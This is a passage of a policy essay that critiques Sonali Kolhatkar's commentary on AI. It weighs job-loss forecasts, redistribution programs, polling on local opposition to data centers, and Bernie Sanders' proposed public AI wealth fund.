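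Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Kolhatkar, because she already attributes the harm to what owners do with AI. She makes a similar argument about social media in her August 2026 column, *Zuckerberg May Finally Pay a Price for Preying on Our Children*, where she accuses Meta of harming children with algorithms that keep them scrolling, as the company intends. But she doesn't address the possibility that employers may not need AI to match human creativity. Bad but cheap substitutes can last for years, which is a reason to doubt that employers who adopt them will soon have to hire people back.

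Blix and Glimmer go too far in dismissing the exposure of hype. If talk of replacing workers works as a threat, its force depends partly on whether workers believe it. A designer who knows that the software fails at half her tasks can bargain harder than one who has only read the advertisement. Exposing the exaggeration helps her, even if it does nothing for someone whose visa the government has canceled.

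### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics treat predictions of AI catastrophe as another way to sell the technology, because the predictions imply that it is very powerful. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna discuss "boosters" and "doomers" in their book *The AI Con*. Bender told KQED that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies and has served to sell an idea.

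Executives' statements over the years don't fit well with the theory that extinction warnings are mainly marketing. If that were true, the companies with the most to sell should issue the most warnings. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and became more optimistic as the company grew. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, issues similar warnings and has no leading AI company to promote.

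The marketing theory has some merit. A young AI lab needs money and recruits more than Microsoft does, and a reputation for taking grave dangers seriously can attract both. By 2026, though, alarm about AI had become a liability for OpenAI. In April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and Altman asked the public to ease tensions. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asks who raised them.

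Kolhatkar never calls extinction warnings a sales pitch, so the dispute barely affects her argument directly. The same test is a bigger problem for her view of job forecasts. In 2024, Altman wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than people think, the opposite of the coming storm she complains about. If both gloomy and soothing forecasts serve owners, then saying that such talk serves owners doesn't explain any particular forecast. The claim needs to specify who is speaking and to whom. That is possible with Jack Dorsey's prediction that most companies would soon follow Block, but a magazine's list of endangered jobs mostly benefits the magazine.

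## Redistribution, public control and the fight over data centers

Near the end of her AI column, Kolhatkar lists five things the government could do to help people prosper: renew the child tax credit, replace private health care with a tax-funded "Medicare for All", raise Social Security benefits, pay reparations to Black people, and guarantee everyone a basic income. She doesn't say what any of this would cost or what should come first. In the text that Janata Weekly reprinted, she argues that such programs "help people because they are designed to help people", while under capitalism the public must have faith that prosperity will spread.

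All five deal with people's livelihoods, and none is a rule for AI systems. They wouldn't require a company to test a model before releasing it or negotiate with staff before replacing them. In the column, Kolhatkar comes closest to calling for regulation when she blames "unregulated capitalism" for the dystopia she fears. She doesn't seem to have asked directly for AI rules in her other columns either, though she may have done so on her weekly program.

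Some of the programs would help a laid-off graphic designer much more than others. Medicare for All might help most, since most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, and a basic income would help with the rent. Higher Social Security benefits would go mainly to retired and disabled people. Reparations are a response to slavery and later discrimination, and the case for them doesn't depend on AI.

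Payments like these leave ownership unchanged. The studio owner who dismissed five designers gained the $300,000 a year they lost. A 40% tax on that gain would raise $120,000, enough to pay each of them $24,000. The owner would keep the other $180,000, along with the software and the power to dismiss more people. This remedy is an odd fit for a column that asks why people have so little control over their lives and ends by suggesting that they replace capitalism.

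The best reply is that money also gives workers bargaining power. A designer with guaranteed health insurance and a basic income can turn down a bad offer or stay on strike for longer, though this gives her no say in what software gets built.

Redistribution, which uses taxes and public programs to shift income or wealth from richer to poorer people, is therefore a weak form of democratic control. Progressives have proposed three other forms of control for AI: safety and labor rules, local vetoes over data centers, and public ownership.

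### What the budget office measured

Kolhatkar supports her programs by citing the Congressional Budget Office report that she mistakes for a study of wealth. The report covers income, federal taxes and means-tested transfers, which are benefits for people with low incomes and few assets. Income is what a household receives in a year, while wealth is what it owns minus what it owes.

She is right that inequality grew, if she means income inequality. According to *What Are the Trends in Household Income and Income Inequality from 1979-2019?* (2022), a blog post that quotes the report, average inflation-adjusted income before transfers and taxes grew 114% for the richest fifth of households, 45% for the poorest fifth and 43% for the three fifths in between. The poorest fifth's income therefore grew slightly faster than the middle's, which doesn't fit a simple story of the rich taking from the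 poor.

Kolhatkar's point about public benefits is mostly right. Inequality rose from 1979 to 2019 whether income is measured before or after transfers and taxes, but transfers and taxes offset more of it in 2019 than in 1979. She jokes that this amounts to saying "People benefitted when given benefits", which is fair, because adding a benefit to someone's income raises it by definition.

The pandemic is better evidence for her position. According to CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income in 2020* (2023), the average income of the poorest fifth fell by 10% before transfers and taxes, but rose by 15% once they were included. Within a year, the government more than made up for a sudden loss of income, which is roughly what she wants it to do for people who lose work to AI.

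This evidence doesn't cover everything on her list, because the growth in means-tested transfers came mainly from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Medicare for All, Social Security and a basic income would also benefit people who aren't poor, so they would cost more for each dollar that reached the poorest fifth.

In 2021, transfers and taxes reduced inequality by almost as much as in 2020, CBO (2024) found, but inequality before transfers and taxes was at a record high, and inequality after them reached its highest level since 2012. If AI quickly shifts income to owners, transfers may have to keep growing just to hold inequality steady. None of these figures measures AI's effect, since even CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) ends with 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

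### Kolhatkar, Meyer and the polls

Kolhatkar's summer 2026 broadcast involves both the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, and the Stop Data Centers Coalition, a campaign launched in June 2026 to demand a nationwide halt to new data centers. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) says more than 500 organizations have joined the call, including health, faith, labor and environmental groups.

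In her introduction on Rising Up With Sonali, Kolhatkar says that data centers use up huge amounts of land and water, cause pollution and add heat to a warming climate. She also says that the trade group's recommendations went into the White House's AI plan, but she doesn't list them, so a listener can't tell whether the lobby changed the plan or asked for things officials already wanted.

Her guest, Thomas Meyer, speaks as a campaigner; he is deputy political director of Food & Water Watch. Most of the transcript is available only to paying subscribers. In the free opening, Meyer explains that most of a data center's water use happens at power plants, which boil water to drive turbines. He also says that recent polls show 70% to 80% of Americans oppose a data center in their community, up from "30%, 40%, 50% just six or eight months ago."

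Meyer is right that most Americans oppose data centers in their area, but slightly overstates the opposition. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put it at 71% in March 2026, well above the 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, found just over 70% in May. But Quinnipiac found 65% in March, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 61% in June and July. Heatmap's figure reached 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), but that was probably after the broadcast.

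He also makes the change sound faster than it was. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports local opposition of 26% in March 2025, 52% that December and 65% in April 2026. His 50% is about right for six to eight months before the broadcast, but the 30% and 40% fit the spring and summer of 2025. The results also depend on the question's wording. In April 2026, opposition was 73% or 74% when Change Research asked about property near voters' own homes.

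One poll differs from all the others. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found 34% opposed to a data center near their home and 38% in favor, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The firm's ties to AI labs are a reason for caution, but the same poll also produced a result unfavorable to the industry, with 49% in favor of a temporary ban on construction and only 16% against.

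### What a local veto can stop

More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange. Brookings reports that local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

A town that refuses a data center keeps its land and avoids the noise, but its residents may still pay to connect one elsewhere to the grid. The Union of Concerned Scientists identified 130 transmission projects, approved in 2024 across seven states, that served only to connect private data centers. They cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95% of that went into charges that all retail customers pay. A rule that made developers pay for their own connections would protect these customers better than a local veto. In August, Josh Riley, a Democratic congressman from New York, introduced a bill to create such a rule.

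Developers can also build elsewhere. The energy analyst Peter Gardett told Heatmap of a "great data center migration" to a band of states from West Texas to Georgia. He was talking mainly about energy and federal policy rather than local bans, but a company that loses a permit in Indiana could also move to those states.

The coalition demands a national halt, which would leave companies no friendlier state to move to. In Heatmap's May poll, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported one. Politicians have been more cautious. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it, and New York's governor paused some state environmental permits for up to a year instead of signing her legislature's bill. A national halt wouldn't stop American companies from building abroad, though it would probably slow them down.

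Local vetoes also don't govern how anyone uses AI. A county can reject a data center while its largest employer replaces half of the office staff with software that runs in another state. Schneier and Nathan Sanders suspect that AI companies would rather fight over construction than over how schools and hospitals use their products. They also think local campaigns work best against speculative projects that might never have gone ahead. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build it.

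The best reply is that a veto gives the public bargaining power. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, proposes a federal moratorium on new AI data centers until strong national safeguards are in place. An essay in Common Dreams proposes limiting the halt to facilities and chips for training the largest models, and lifting it for developers that meet safety, environmental and labor standards. The narrower halt is better because a general ban would also affect the computers that hospitals and universities need.

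It is unclear whether most opponents want that bargain. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* compared attitudes to data centers, warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants, and concluded that people's opinions of data centers are really opinions of the AI industry. A survey for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, found that most respondents supported data centers that handle online banking or video streaming, but fewer supported those that train AI.

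But Change Research found almost no difference in local opposition when its question mentioned AI, and the opponents Gallup surveyed talked mostly about water, energy and pollution. In the Annenberg surveys, local opposition rose by 12 points in four months, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. If people opposed data centers simply because they disliked AI, those views should have become more negative too. I expect many opponents would accept a data center that covered its own costs, regardless of how its software affected office jobs elsewhere.

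### Rules for companies and employers

Safety and labor rules address AI's uses more directly. The Common Dreams essay calls for licenses to train large new models, independent safety tests, disclosure of serious incidents, and legal liability for preventable harm. These rules would do more than any of Kolhatkar's programs to address the risks of propaganda and extinction, which she calls valid worries. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government does too little to regulate AI. The main obstacle in the United States is political. The Nation reports that Trump's March 2026 legislative framework would override state AI laws.

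Labor rules are harder to write because the same program can assist workers or automate their jobs. The journalist Karen Hao told Democracy Now! (2025) that guardrails should push companies toward technologies that assist labor and away from ones that automate it. The studio's design software could do either, depending on whether the owner shortens everyone's week or dismisses five workers. A useful rule would probably have to apply to the employer, for example by requiring notice, severance pay or negotiation before AI-related job cuts.

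Kolhatkar argues that job losses are an employer's choice. If so, the obvious remedy is a law or contract that limits that choice. She proposes neither, which is the largest gap in her list of proposals.

### A public half of the AI companies

Senator Sanders would go much further than rules, with a June 2026 bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Large companies would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses. The tax would apply to any company that reaches $200 million in annual AI sales (Associated Press, 2026).

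Kolhatkar's AI column came out three years before the bill, and her introduction to the data center broadcast doesn't mention the bill, so neither is an endorsement. The bill addresses who owns the companies, a subject her five programs don't cover.

Sanders wants the fund to pay out 5% a year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Most households would welcome the money, but it wouldn't replace a designer's $60,000 salary. If the companies' dividends didn't cover the payout, the fund would have to sell shares.

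Sanders told the Associated Press that the public wouldn't lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". He is right in the sense that the public wouldn't have paid for the shares, but if they lost half their value, a 5% payout would fall to about $500 a person. His proposed moratorium on data centers could also reduce the shares' value.

Critics quoted by The Center Square call the idea "nutty" and predict that companies would move offshore. Congress could discourage that by taxing companies that leave, or by making the public stake a condition of selling AI in the United States. The second measure would also apply to foreign companies, which might decide that the American market isn't worth half their stock.

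State ownership concentrates power too, and this worries me more. One commission would vote half the shares of every leading AI company, so firms that now compete would share a dominant owner. The fund would also gain about half of any profit the companies made by replacing workers, which might make the government slower to protect those workers. The president would nominate the commissioners, and Kolhatkar's column on Disney explains why she wouldn't trust a politician merely because he had taken power from a company.

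Sanders can reply that this power is already held by a handful of executives whom voters cannot remove. Under his bill, the president would have to choose from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm each choice. Those checks are better than none, but they work only if Congress is willing to stand up to the president.

Schneier and Sanders prefer "Public AI", systems developed under public control as an alternative to the companies' products. This would add a competitor rather than put all the existing ones under a single owner. It would also need a lot of computing power, and a halt to all new data centers would make that harder to get.
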